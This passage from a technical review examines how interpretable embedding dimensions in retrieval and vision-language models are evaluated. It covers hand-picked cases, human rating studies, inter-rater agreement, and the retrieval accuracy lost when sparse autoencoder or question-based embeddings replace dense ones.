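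The second query asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, and how often. The system ranked an irrelevant passage about acne patients (Passage A) fourth and the passage containing the answer (Passage B) only 23rd.

| Feature | Query | Passage A | Passage B | Share of A's score | Share of B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
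| retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.248 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.044 |

Bouchacourt and Brison point out that "infant health" is inactive on passage A, which never mentions infants. The zero is correct, and it shows that A outranked B without gaining any score for the patients the query asks about. A zero can't raise a score, so something else must explain A's higher rank. Passage B describes laboratory monitoring without using the term. It recommends blood-lipid and liver tests after one month and then every three months, yet "laboratory" and "surveillance" are both zero for B. If B had A's values on these two features, its score would rise from about 0.41 to 0.48 after rescaling, roughly level with A's.

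The four features make up only 53% of A's score and 35% of B's. They give A a lead of 0.11, but its actual lead was about 0.08, so the features left out of the table must favour B, the right passage, by about 0.04. Choosing the features that differ most made A's lead look larger than it was.

### What one case can establish

A single case can refute a general claim. The duck example disproves the claim that VDR's strongest words always name what a photo shows. A case can also expose a fault worth fixing, such as the inactive "laboratory" feature.

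Cases are also a good source of hypotheses. When Bouchacourt and Brison applied their SAE to a nutrition dataset, the second result for the query "How to Help Prevent Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms" was a passage about preventing Alzheimer's disease. Of the four features they list, only "venous thromboembolism prevention" is active on this passage, with an activation of 0.331. The passage isn't about blood clots, so the feature may respond to prevention in general. A description test could check this by comparing the old description with the broader one on new texts.

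Hand-picked cases can't show how often a method works. Zhou and colleagues chose how many successes and failures to print, so their eight of each don't mean that VDR fails on half of all photos. They write that their main examples "vividly demonstrate" that the values explain the input, which is more than a few chosen photos can show. Even if only one photo in ten gave a sensible cloud, someone who looked through 80 could expect to find eight good ones.

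Korznikov and colleagues looked for good examples among the features of their partly random SAEs and found ones described as "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Some of their examples came from the SAE with random encoder weights. A reader who saw only those examples would not have guessed that most of that SAE's features did poorly on the description test.

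### Seeing sense in a list of words

Readers can also find a connection where there is none. Nguyen and colleagues' free model assigned the words "electric", "forest" and "national" to a photo of dogs in a car. A reader could make these words seem to fit by supposing that the car is electric and the dogs are going to a national forest, but the photo supports neither idea.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection makes it easy for researchers to pick examples that suit them and can act as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces what they already believe. They advise being most sceptical of the pictures that feel most intuitive.

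The longer the list of active words, the more likely it is that some will fit the input by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. A VDR embedding of a photo has 512 active words, so a reader who searches it for words that fit will probably find some by chance. Looking only at the few strongest words reduces this risk, provided the researcher decides in advance how many to look at.

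### Making cases more informative

The simplest improvement is to choose cases at random. Heap and colleagues, for example, print a random sample of SAE features for each version of a language model, along with the texts that activate them most. Readers can estimate a success rate from random cases, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Eight successes in 16 random photos would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%. Ninety successes in 100 would narrow the range to about 82–95%.

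Leavitt and Morcos also recommend showing where an example lies in the overall distribution. In the four pairs of passages that Bouchacourt and Brison compare, the four printed features contribute between 35% and 77% of a score. A program could compare the first- and sixth-ranked passages in the same way for all 400 test queries to show whether the kidney-stones case is typical.

Researchers can also write down what they expect before they look at the result. Someone who had read passage B on retinoids would probably have predicted that "laboratory" would be active, but its value was zero. Bouchacourt and Brison note that the passage contains neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring", which may well be the reason, but an explanation found after the result still needs to be tested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends clear criteria for success or failure,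 so that a claim can turn out to be false.

Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect can provide such a test. If the feature is zero because the word "laboratory" is missing, adding it to the sentence about liver tests should activate the feature. If "pandemic impact" responds to the impact of illness in general, it should weaken when the query is only about how well people with kidney stones live. For photos, one could edit out the boat and check whether *boat* falls while *dog* stays about the same. These tests change the input instead of the embedding, so they show what a dimension responds to.

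Another of Bouchacourt and Brison's cases comes close to such a pair. The query is whether smoking during pregnancy harms the child and mother. A feature for women and mothers adds 0.068 to the score of a relevant passage and nothing to the scores of two passages about fathers who smoke. The relevant passage outscores those two by 0.056 and 0.027, both less than the feature adds. This fits the feature's description well, but the passages also differ in other ways. The query also activates a feature for the influence of fathers, at 0.188, although it doesn't mention fathers.

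A control shows how good a list looks when it can't be informative. Zhou and colleagues' ablation provides one for whole collections. When they removed the plain-word term from training, the most active words lost their connection to the images. Mixing that model's word clouds for single photos with those from the normal model would show whether readers can tell the difference. Shuffling the names of the dimensions requires no training, but random words and word pieces are easy to recognise as nonsense. A stricter control pairs the photo with the lists of other photos, which look just as sensible but describe something else.

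*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random versions are enough for a basic statistical test. If a judge who doesn't know which list is real rates it above 20 lists from other photos, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The paper doesn't call for such tests in exploratory work, where the aim is only to find hypotheses.

The result of a control also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated Adebayo and colleagues' test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, and a method that had failed the original test passed. If every photo in a collection shows a dog on a boat, other photos' lists will fit a photo almost as well as its own, and even an excellent embedding will seem to fail. If the photos have nothing in common, even a crude embedding will pass. The most useful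 comparison is with photos that share some of the content, such as a dog on a sofa or a guitarist on a boat.

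## Human assessment of embedding dimensions

Researchers have asked people to rate the words assigned to a photo by an embedding, identify a passage from its features, predict a ranking and predict activations. The last three tasks have correct answers, so their results are easier to check than ratings, which are opinions.

### Rating the words for a photo

Zhou and colleagues compared VDR's words for photos with captions from BLIP, a leading captioning model at the time. Before the main study, evaluators who couldn't see the photos chose the most understandable of VDR's five strongest words for each photo. From each BLIP caption, they chose up to five words that best captured its meaning.

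Ten other people from universities then judged the results for 20 photos. They were satisfied that VDR's words captured the photo's key concepts in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for BLIP's words and 76% for BLIP's full captions. When they had to choose which set of words described the photo more accurately, they picked VDR's in 48% of cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that VDR explains photos about as well as the captioning model does.

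If all ten people compared the two sets for all 20 photos, 48% means 96 of 200 judgements. But these are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, because people who look at the same photo and the same words will tend to agree. With $m$ judgements per photo and a correlation of $\rho$ between two people's judgements of the same photo, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{200}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

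With $m=10$ and $\rho=0$, the 95% range is 41–55%. A moderate correlation of 0.3 widens it to 35–61%. If everyone agreed about every photo, the study would amount to only 20 judgements, and the range would be 26–70%. Zhou and colleagues don't report $\rho$, so the result is consistent with equal quality or a clear preference for either system. The gap between 92% and 85% is similarly uncertain. It comes to 14 judgements, which two photos could produce if seven people liked only VDR's words for each.

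The picking step probably helped VDR more than BLIP. A caption is ordinary English, so picking from it mostly removes words like "a" and "on". VDR's list can contain fragments such as "gi", which an evaluator can drop without seeing the photo of the giraffe. If each of VDR's five strongest words had an independent 50% chance of being useless, all five would be useful for only 3% of photos, but at least two would be useful for 81%. Two words such as "dog" and "boat" might be enough to satisfy a participant. The 92% therefore applies to VDR's words after a person has edited them. A reader of the raw embedding would see all five, along with hundreds of weaker ones.

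Zhou and colleagues suggest that full captions did worse because they sometimes get details wrong, such as a location or a number. If so, people can be less satisfied with a description because it says more. "Two dogs on a boat" is wrong if there are three dogs, while the separate words "dog" and "boat" are still right. The participants saw VDR's words in random order, so position couldn't influence them, but they also couldn't see which word had the highest value. Their ratings are evidence for the presence claim for at most five words per photo, but they don't test whether the sizes of the activations make sense.

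### Comparing the images behind two features

The user study in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* was much larger. In it, 71 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of features for two cents per answer, with three answers per pair. They judged which feature's 16 strongest images were more focused on one thing, without seeing any names.

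The majority agreed with the automatic monosemanticity score in 79% of pairs, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice to include roughly as many pairs with large score differences as with small ones. Within a single SAE, most differences are small. In one of the SAEs tested, scores averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two random features would often differ by less than 0.2. For pairs that close, people agreed with the score only 56–66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score is therefore good at separating clear features from muddled ones but poor at ranking features of similar quality.

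The score depends on the similarity model, which Filus and Pokuciński criticise, but this matters less when comparing two features. When the user study's researchers replaced DINOv2 with CLIP, the score's agreement with people changed by at most six percentage points in any group of pairs.

Asking people to choose between two features also can't show that either has a clear meaning. A feature whose photos show assorted animals looks more focused than one whose photos show unrelated things, even if no one could say which animals activate it.

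### Identifying a passage from its features

Park and colleagues tested whether people can identify a passage from descriptions of its features. They drew 600 random passages from MS MARCO and mixed each one with nine other random passages. Six graduate students in machine learning, none of them an author, saw descriptions of the original passage's active features, along with their activation strengths, and had to pick that passage out of the ten. They were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

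This tests the content and presence claims together, because descriptions can lead to the right passage only if it contains some of what they describe. But one good description may be enough. Suppose a reader uses a single description that fits the target and a fraction $p$ of all other passages, and guesses among the passages that fit. The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{10}}{10\,p}$$

For a topic that fits one passage in a hundred, this gives 96%, slightly more than the students achieved with the whole list.

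An example from the study shows that a student could get the right answer even when some features are wrong. The target's strongest feature is about the forehead, with an activation of 3.15, and one of the candidates is a list of medical questions that begins with how to cure sunburn on the forehead. No other printed candidate is a close match, so a student could ignore the target's features for the town of Reston (1.54), llamas (1.44) and property foreclosure (1.43). The medical questions mention none of these. They do mention Restylane, a cosmetic filler, so perhaps the Reston feature responds to the spelling.

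Distractors on the same topic would make the task harder. If all ten passages were about skin problems, the forehead feature might still be enough, but a general acne feature would not.

Park and colleagues also adjusted the activations before showing them, multiplying each by a factor that is larger for rarer features. For the passage about prices in the 1960s, this reduced the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0 and raised the feature for financial benchmarks of 1960 from 0.90 to 5.80. The adjusted list is much easier to read, but it leaves out a feature that is strong in the actual code.

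### Predicting which passage ranks higher

Given a query and two passages, the same six students also tried to predict which passage SimLM ranked higher. "Retrieved" here means that SimLM placed the passage in its top 1,000.

| Pair of passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both relevant and both retrieved | 0.903 |
| One relevant and retrieved, one relevant but not retrieved | 0.938 |
| One irrelevant but retrieved, one relevant but not retrieved | 0.921 |

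Each setting had about 200 pairs, which gives a margin of error of around four percentage points, so the differences between the rows mean little.

All three figures are far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the students could read the query and both passages as well as the features. SimLM is a good retriever, so someone who picked the passage that seemed to answer the query better would often be right. Park and colleagues don't report how students did without the features. An accuracy of 70% or 80% from the texts alone would not be surprising in the first two settings.

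In the third setting, the relevant passage is the one SimLM missed, so a student who chose by relevance would tend to score below 50%. The accuracy of 92.1% is therefore the best evidence in the study that students learned something about SimLM from the features that they couldn't get from the texts.

The students may not have relied on the descriptions, however. The display highlighted the features that a passage shared with the query and gave their activations. In one example, the query asks about the weather in Jamaica and activates "year-round tropical warm humid climate" at 13.24. That feature's activation is 3.65 for the passage about April and 9.29 for the passage about October. The October passage also shares two more of the query's printed features. A student could choose October by comparing the numbers, without reading the descriptions, and would make the same choice if every description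 were wrong.

The numbers alone are probably enough for this task. Park and colleagues also ranked passages using embeddings rebuilt from the same SAE, and the rank correlation with SimLM's original ranking was about 0.93. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings agree on the order of about 88% of random pairs. A program could therefore come close to the students' accuracy without using the descriptions. The task supports the claim that SimLM's scores depend on what the features represent, but it provides little evidence about the features' names.

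### Predicting activations

Bouchacourt and Brison gave a description test to five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company that employs both researchers. The test had 30 features, each with a description and one passage. Half of the passages activated their feature. The clinicians rated how likely each passage was to activate its feature, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"), and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

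The clinicians' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers. The clinicians classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three errors were missed activations. Given one active and one inactive passage, they rated the active one higher 92% of the time. Unlike the ranking task, this test depends on the descriptions, because the clinicians had no activations to compare.

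With only 30 passages, the 95% range is about 74–97% for the share of correct answers and about 0.63–0.91 for the correlation. The choice of features is a bigger problem. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, which are the top 2.5% of the 2,379 they had scored on the collection they trained on. Features that a language model can predict well from their descriptions are likely to be easy for doctors too. The difference between the clinicians' 0.81 and MedGemma's average of 0.44 therefore reflects the quality of both the judge and the features. Giving MedGemma the same 30 passages would separate the two effects.

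Averaging also makes the clinicians look better than any one of them probably was. If each clinician's ratings have a correlation of $r_1$ with the correct answers and of $c$ with each other clinician's ratings, the average of five has a correlation of

$$r_5=r_1\sqrt{\frac{5}{1+4c}}$$

An $r_5$ of 0.81 implies an $r_1$ of about 0.63 if $c$ is 0.5, or 0.74 if $c$ is 0.8. Bouchacourt and Brison don't report $c$. A patient or doctor who used the system would read the descriptions alone, so the lower figure is more relevant.

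*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, used 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers instead of picking the best dimensions. Five automatic methods had each described every neuron. Crowd workers saw a description with 15 images at a time and ticked the images that matched it. The researchers then computed the correlation between the ticks and the neuron's activations. Most earlier studies had shown people only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which can't reveal whether the description also fits many images that don't activate it.

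The best method's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.18 for one classifier and 0.15 for the other. The worst method's averaged 0.07. The descriptions were of raw classifier neurons, and descriptions of SAE features of retrieval embeddings would probably do better. Even so, the contrast with 0.81 shows how much a result can depend on testing random dimensions across their whole range.

Workers' mistakes explain some of the low correlation. On five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, individual answers were wrong 13% of the time. Errors at this rate greatly lower the correlation when the concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, workers with that error rate would tick about 44 of the lizard images and 6,500 others, so fewer than one in a hundred ticked images would contain a lizard.

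Oikarinen and colleagues mostly showed workers images that activated the neuron strongly and that another model, SigLIP, rated as likely to match the description. They then weighted the answers to correct for this selection. They also combined answers from different workers using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images match a description and workers err 13% of the time, a tick from one worker raises the probability of a match to only 6%, while ticks from two workers raise it to 31%. These changes cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

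Another version of the analysis used SigLIP's estimate instead of 1% as the starting probability. This raised the best method's correlation for the second classifier from 0.15 to 0.24. SigLIP may have corrected some of the workers' mistakes, but the higher figure is no longer a purely human assessment.

### Whether people agree with one another and with language models

When a task has no correct answer, agreement between raters is the main check on whether they are judging the same thing. The percentage of matching answers can mislead, because two people who both say "yes" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

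$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

Zhou and colleagues do not report agreement between raters for VDR, but some recent studies of SAE features in language models do. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience in interpretability independently rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84. They also labelled how a feature's inputs relate to its effect on the output, and their unweighted kappa on that task was only 0.58. Even specialists can agree on how plausible an interpretation is but disagree about a more specific question.

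The same study converted human ratings and an automatic score to pass or fail, and the score matched one rater on 38 of the 40 features and the other on 37. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) found that the language model GPT-5-mini gave the same answers as human annotators 97.3% of the time in a description test of 30 features, but the resulting scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.74. If nearly all features score well, a few different answers can change their ranking, so a judge that is reliable on single answers can still be mediocre at ranking features.

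Agreement was much worse in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where a large language model and a panel of three psychologists separately judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. A study that relied on the model alone would therefore have reported about twice as many valid features. The psychologists rejected 64% of the features the model accepted, although the paper emphasises that the model found 75% of those the psychologists accepted. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.31.

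Agreement also varies with the question. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people and language models grade explanations of how parts of a network work together. The kappa between people and models was 0.86 for one measure of the final answer and 0.75 for another, but 0.48 for whether the plan for validating an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another on that question.

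For one image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues found that an automatic score based on SigLIP ranked the five description methods in the same order as the workers did. For the other classifier, the automatic score ranked one method fourth, while the workers ranked it second. Using an automatic score to compare whole methods seems safer than using it to assess a single feature, because errors on individual features can average out.

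### Designing a sound study

| Task | Claim it tests | Change that would strengthen the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rating words for a photo (Zhou and colleagues) | Presence, for a few strong words | Show all five words and include lists from similar photos |
| Comparing image sets (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*) | Content, without a name | Include images with weaker activations |
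| Identifying a passage (Park and colleagues) | Content and presence, for some of the features | Use distractors on the same topic |
| Predicting a ranking (Park and colleagues) | Use, for the list as a whole | Add groups with no features and with shuffled names |
| Predicting activations (Bouchacourt and Brison) | Content, with a name | Draw features from the whole SAE |

A study should choose dimensions at random from those active on some minimum number of inputs. If the researchers care more about common dimensions, they can sample those more often and weight the results accordingly. Even when the photos or passages are chosen at random, people should see the words on which a dimension is weakly active as well as those on which it is strongest, because the weaker ones also affect the score.

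The assessment also needs a group that does the task without the explanation. For the ranking task, some students would get only the query and the two passages. Others would also see the activations of the shared features, labeled with numbers such as "feature 16018" instead of descriptions. Comparing these two groups would show what the activations contribute, and comparing the second group with a third that sees the real descriptions would show what the descriptions add.

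A fourth group would see the same activations, but with the descriptions swapped between features. If these students did as well as those given the real descriptions, the real descriptions would not be helping. If they did worse than the students given no descriptions, people must be reading the descriptions and trusting them. The swaps should be between features on related topics, such as "kidney stones" and "kidney disease", because a student would quickly learn to ignore a description about llamas on a medical passage.

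At least two people should judge each item so that the researchers can report agreement, but beyond that, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. Suppose Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure the preference for VDR to within five percentage points, and two people's judgements of the same photo had a correlation of 0.3. They would need about 1,420 judgements on 142 photos with ten people per photo, but only 500 judgements on 250 photos with two.

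## What readable dimensions cost in retrieval accuracy

To measure how much retrieval accuracy is lost by making dimensions readable, researchers need to compare a readable embedding with an opaque one that is otherwise as similar as possible. This is easy with an SAE, because its codes come from a particular dense embedding, which can serve as the opaque one. Most question and anchor embeddings are also built on a dense encoder, so a similar comparison works for them.

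### Accuracy at different levels of sparsity

Park and colleagues rebuilt SimLM's embeddings from SAE features and searched MS MARCO with the rebuilt versions.

| Active features per text | Variance lost in rebuilding | MRR@10 | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | none | 0.411 | 0.986 |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 0.980 |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 0.973 |
| 48 | 16% | 0.338 | 0.968 |
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 0.964 |

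With 32 features, MRR@10 fell by a fifth but Recall@1000 fell by only 2%. The rebuilt embeddings still find the relevant passage among 8.8 million, but often rank it below similar passages. The SAE with 32 features also did best on the intruder test, so the most coherent features reduced retrieval accuracy the most.

Park and colleagues also tried ranking by the features themselves, which gives each feature an exact share of the score. For $N$ passages, of which $n_i$ activate feature $i$, the score is

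$$s(q,d)=\sum_i f_q(i)\,f_d(i)\,\log\frac{N}{1+n_i}$$

The logarithm gives rare features more weight. The functions $f_q$ and $f_d$ shrink large activations. $f_q$ turns a query activation $z$ into $z(1+c)/(z+c)$, so with $c=1$, an activation of 1 stays at 1 and an activation of 4 becomes 1.6. $f_d$ also corrects for the passage's total activation.

Ranking directly by readable features reached an MRR@10 of 0.343 with the 32-feature SAE, storing at most 24 features per passage, and 0.368 with the 128-feature SAE, storing at most 65. The rebuilt embeddings scored 0.328 and 0.371, so ranking by features lost little or no accuracy beyond what the SAE had already lost.

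The loss was larger on difficult queries. For 988 of the 6,980 test queries, BM25 didn't place the right passage in its top 1,000, usually because the query and the passage use different words. On these queries, SimLM had an MRR@10 of 0.185 and the best feature-based version had 0.143. The feature-based score is 23% lower, compared with 10% lower over all queries, though Park and colleagues call the results "on par". SPLADE v2 scored 0.106, so the features handled these queries better than a vocabulary embedding did.

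### Separating relevance labels from sparsity

In Bouchacourt and Brison's medical experiments, the readable codes beat the original embeddings on CURE, the collection the SAE was trained on. For the encoder BGE, NDCG@10 rose from 53.1 to 57.1 with 64 active features. But the SAE's InfoNCE loss term used CURE's relevance labels, and this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from those labels.

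Their other experiments can separate the two effects. They trained some SAEs without the InfoNCE term, using labels only to decide which version to keep. They also trained codes that aren't sparse, with as many active dimensions as the original embedding has numbers. The table gives the change in NDCG@10 relative to the original embeddings, for BGE and Google's Gemini encoder. The last two columns are averages over the five collections they didn't train on.

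| Encoder and active features | CURE, no labels | CURE, labels | Other five, no labels | Other five, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, 64 | −5.2 | +4.0 | −5.1 | −5.8 |
| BGE, 256 | +0.1 | +7.4 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| BGE, not sparse | +1.2 | +8.8 | about 0 | −1.7 |
| Gemini, 64 | −7.0 | +5.3 | −10.0 | −10.9 |
| Gemini, 256 | −3.1 | +7.1 | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Gemini, not sparse | −0.2 | +9.3 | −0.1 | −6.8 |

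The labels account for the gain on CURE. They added 7 to 12 points at every level of sparsity, while sparsity alone lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

On the other collections, training on the labels lowered the accuracy of the non-sparse codes, especially Gemini's, but changed that of the sparse codes by less than one point. Bouchacourt and Brison conclude that sparsity limits overfitting to CURE. This is plausible for 256 features, where the sparse Gemini code lost less than the non-sparse one trained on the same labels. With 64 features, the sparse code had already lost ten points before training on the labels, so limiting overfitting had little benefit.

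Sparsity with 256 features barely reduced BGE's accuracy. For MedEmbed, a medical version of BGE, accuracy on the other five collections rose by 0.5 points without labels. Gemini's accuracy fell by five points with the same number of features. Its embeddings have 3,072 numbers and BGE's have 1,024, so 256 features may be too few for Gemini. These averages are uncertain because three of the five collections have only 77 to 103 queries, and the 95% ranges for single results are often several points wide.

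A code that loses little retrieval accuracy isn't necessarily readable. Bouchacourt and Brison ran their description test for BGE on the SAE with 64 features, which lowers accuracy by about five points without labels. The version with 256 features might do worse on that test, as Park and colleagues' less sparse SAEs did on intruder tests.

### Embeddings made of answers and anchor texts

Question embeddings fix the meaning of each dimension before any text is embedded. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called QA-Emb, mainly to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. For one listener, 29 questions predicted this activity slightly better than an established set of 985 word statistics.

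Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,000 questions and a smaller language model answer them for 4,000 MS MARCO queries and 5,210 passages. They used a quarter of the queries to learn one weight per question. On the remaining queries, the weighted answers achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25 and 0.80 for the two combined. The answers contain some information that BM25 misses, but they are a poor replacement for BM25.

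Answering questions with a language model is also expensive. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* estimates that GPT-4o-mini would cost $244,551 to answer 10,000 questions about each passage in MS MARCO. The paper's own system, CQG-MBQA, does it for $41. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for only 1,000 texts, and a small network $C_i$ learns to predict the answer from a dense embedding:

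$$y_i=1\ \text{ if }\ \sigma\bigl(C_i(\mathrm{Enc}(t))\bigr)>\tau,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\mathrm{Enc}(t)$ is the embedding of text $t$ from the UAE encoder, $\sigma$ turns the network's output into a probability, and $\tau$ is a threshold, normally 0.5.

CQG-MBQA also produces more specific questions. It groups the training texts into 5,000 clusters, gives GPT-4o-mini some texts from one cluster, some from its neighbours and some from elsewhere, and asks for questions whose answer is yes only for the first group. For a cluster about whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" would also include sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" would include giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" excludes both. The system then tests each question on new texts and scores it by the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. A question answered yes for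 four of five texts inside the cluster and one of five outside scores 0.6.

Oda and colleagues arranged such questions in four levels, from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones. LDIR, by Wang and colleagues, uses anchor texts instead of questions. It picks them one at a time so that they lie far apart in the encoder's space and cover different subjects.

The first row of the next table is the baseline, the UAE encoder, which all the readable systems in the table use except bag-of-words and BM25. Similarity is the rank correlation (times 100) between the cosine of two sentences' embeddings and people's ratings of how alike the sentences are. Clustering measures how well groups of embeddings match known categories. Retrieval is the average NDCG@10 on six datasets, including a small sample of MS MARCO.

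| Embedding | Dimensions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, opaque | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 38.7 | 46.7 |
| Oda and colleagues, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Oda and colleagues, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Oda and colleagues, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Oda and colleagues, level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
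| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| QA-Emb's question style, same answering method | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Bag-of-words | 28,996 | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| BM25 | one per word | | | 43.2 |

The best question embedding kept 92% of UAE's score on similarity but only 56% on retrieval, where it did worse than BM25. Someone who looked only at the similarity results would greatly underestimate the loss in retrieval accuracy.

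Retrieval accuracy probably drops more because retrieval depends on details. Two articles about blood pressure may get the same answers to nearly every question, even if only one gives the number a patient asked about. On SciFact, where the task is to find evidence for a specific scientific claim, level 4 scored 25.4 and UAE scored 74.1. The gap was much smaller on ArguAna (55.0 and 66.2), where each query is a whole argument and so provides more text for answering the questions.

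### Counting the questions a person has to read

CQG-MBQA's researchers measured interpretability by "cognitive load", the number of questions to which both texts have the answer yes. For two binary embeddings $u$ and $v$, this is the inner product:

$$\mathrm{load}(u,v)=\sum_i u_i v_i$$

Here is an invented example.

| Question | "A dog sleeps on a boat" | "A spaniel guards a fishing boat" |
|---|---|---|
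| Does it mention an animal? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention a boat? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it describe rest? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it describe protection? | 0 | 1 |
| Does it mention music? | 0 | 0 |

The load is 2, because only the first two questions have a yes for both. The cosine is $2/\sqrt{3\times3}$, or 0.67.

On the similarity datasets, the average load was 1,467 for QA-Emb's style of question, 449 for CQG-MBQA and 6 for bag-of-words. Few people would read 449 questions to find out why two sentences match. Wang and colleagues estimate from CQG-MBQA's published curves that using only 1,000 questions would cut the load to 43 and lower the similarity score only from 77.6 to 75.2. But on retrieval, Oda and colleagues' set of 861 questions scored only about half as well as their set of 13,914.

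Raising the threshold $\tau$ also reduces the load, because fewer answers count as yes. In Oda and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on all three tasks was highest at a threshold of around 0.3 and fell gradually above it. They extended the definition of load to the other two tasks. For retrieval, load is the number of questions with a yes for both the query and the top-ranked passage, and for clustering, it is the number with a yes for every text in the cluster.

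Showing the reader more general questions reduces the load further. A language model chooses a general "parent" for each specific question by estimating whether a yes to the specific question implies a yes to the general one. The score still uses the specific questions, so accuracy doesn't change. In one example, the query is about what level of blood pressure is too low, and the passage is about low blood pressure. Their four shared questions become two: "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?" and "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?"

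The reader now has two questions to read instead of four, but neither mentions blood pressure or even health, as one of the original four did. These two questions also did not produce the score. For many pairs of levels, the specific question implied the general one in little more than two thirds of cases, according to the model, so the answers to some of the replacement questions may be false even when the original answer is true.

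The load, a count of active questions, measures effort but not whether the answers are correct. A system that answered no to every question would have a perfect load of 0. Shuffling the questions among the dimensions would leave every load unchanged but make the explanations nonsense. Adding a reworded copy of each question would double the load without adding any information about the text.

The load also leaves out the questions that aren't shared, which are part of the explanation. In the example of the two boats, the unshared questions about rest and protection lower the cosine from 1 to 0.67, so a reader who sees only the shared questions doesn't learn why the score isn't higher.

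Different kinds of dimension are even harder to compare. To calculate a load for LDIR, Wang and colleagues set each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0, so the load could not exceed 25. The version with 500 anchors had a load of 14. But reading 14 anchor texts takes longer than reading 14 words, and the reader still has to work out what each anchor has in common with the input. Wang and colleagues say that how best to measure load for dense embeddings is still an open question.

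### Whether the answers are right

Yes/no questions supply some of the missing correct answers, because anyone can read a text and check whether it mentions an animal, for example. This tests the claim that a property is present in the text.

On texts they hadn't trained on, CQG-MBQA's small networks matched 96% of about 959,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini, the language model that supplied their training data. A program that always answered no would have matched 88%, because 88% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were no. Only 74% of the networks' yes answers matched GPT-4o-mini's. The explanation shown to a user consists of yes answers, so about a quarter of it would contradict GPT-4o-mini's answers.

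The problem may be worse in ordinary use, because half of the texts sampled for each question came from the cluster the question was based on, where yes is common. The networks marked 97% of the true yeses correctly and wrongly marked about 4.5% of the other texts as yes. If only 5% of ordinary texts were true yeses and these error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the yes answers would be wrong. Unrelated texts are easier to reject, so the real share of wrong yeses is probably lower, but the 74% shouldn't be applied to a whole collection without testing.

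These figures assume that GPT-4o-mini's answers are correct. Benara and colleagues tested other language models on 54 datasets with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on the worst dataset, where the question was "Is the input about math research?" The texts whose correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of them.

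Some questions have no clear answer. In one of CQG-MBQA's examples, the text is only the title of a study on cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people. The system answers yes to "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?" A reader could reasonably disagree, since ageing isn't a neurological condition. The system also labels the study's method "aligned with scientific standards", which nobody can check from a title.

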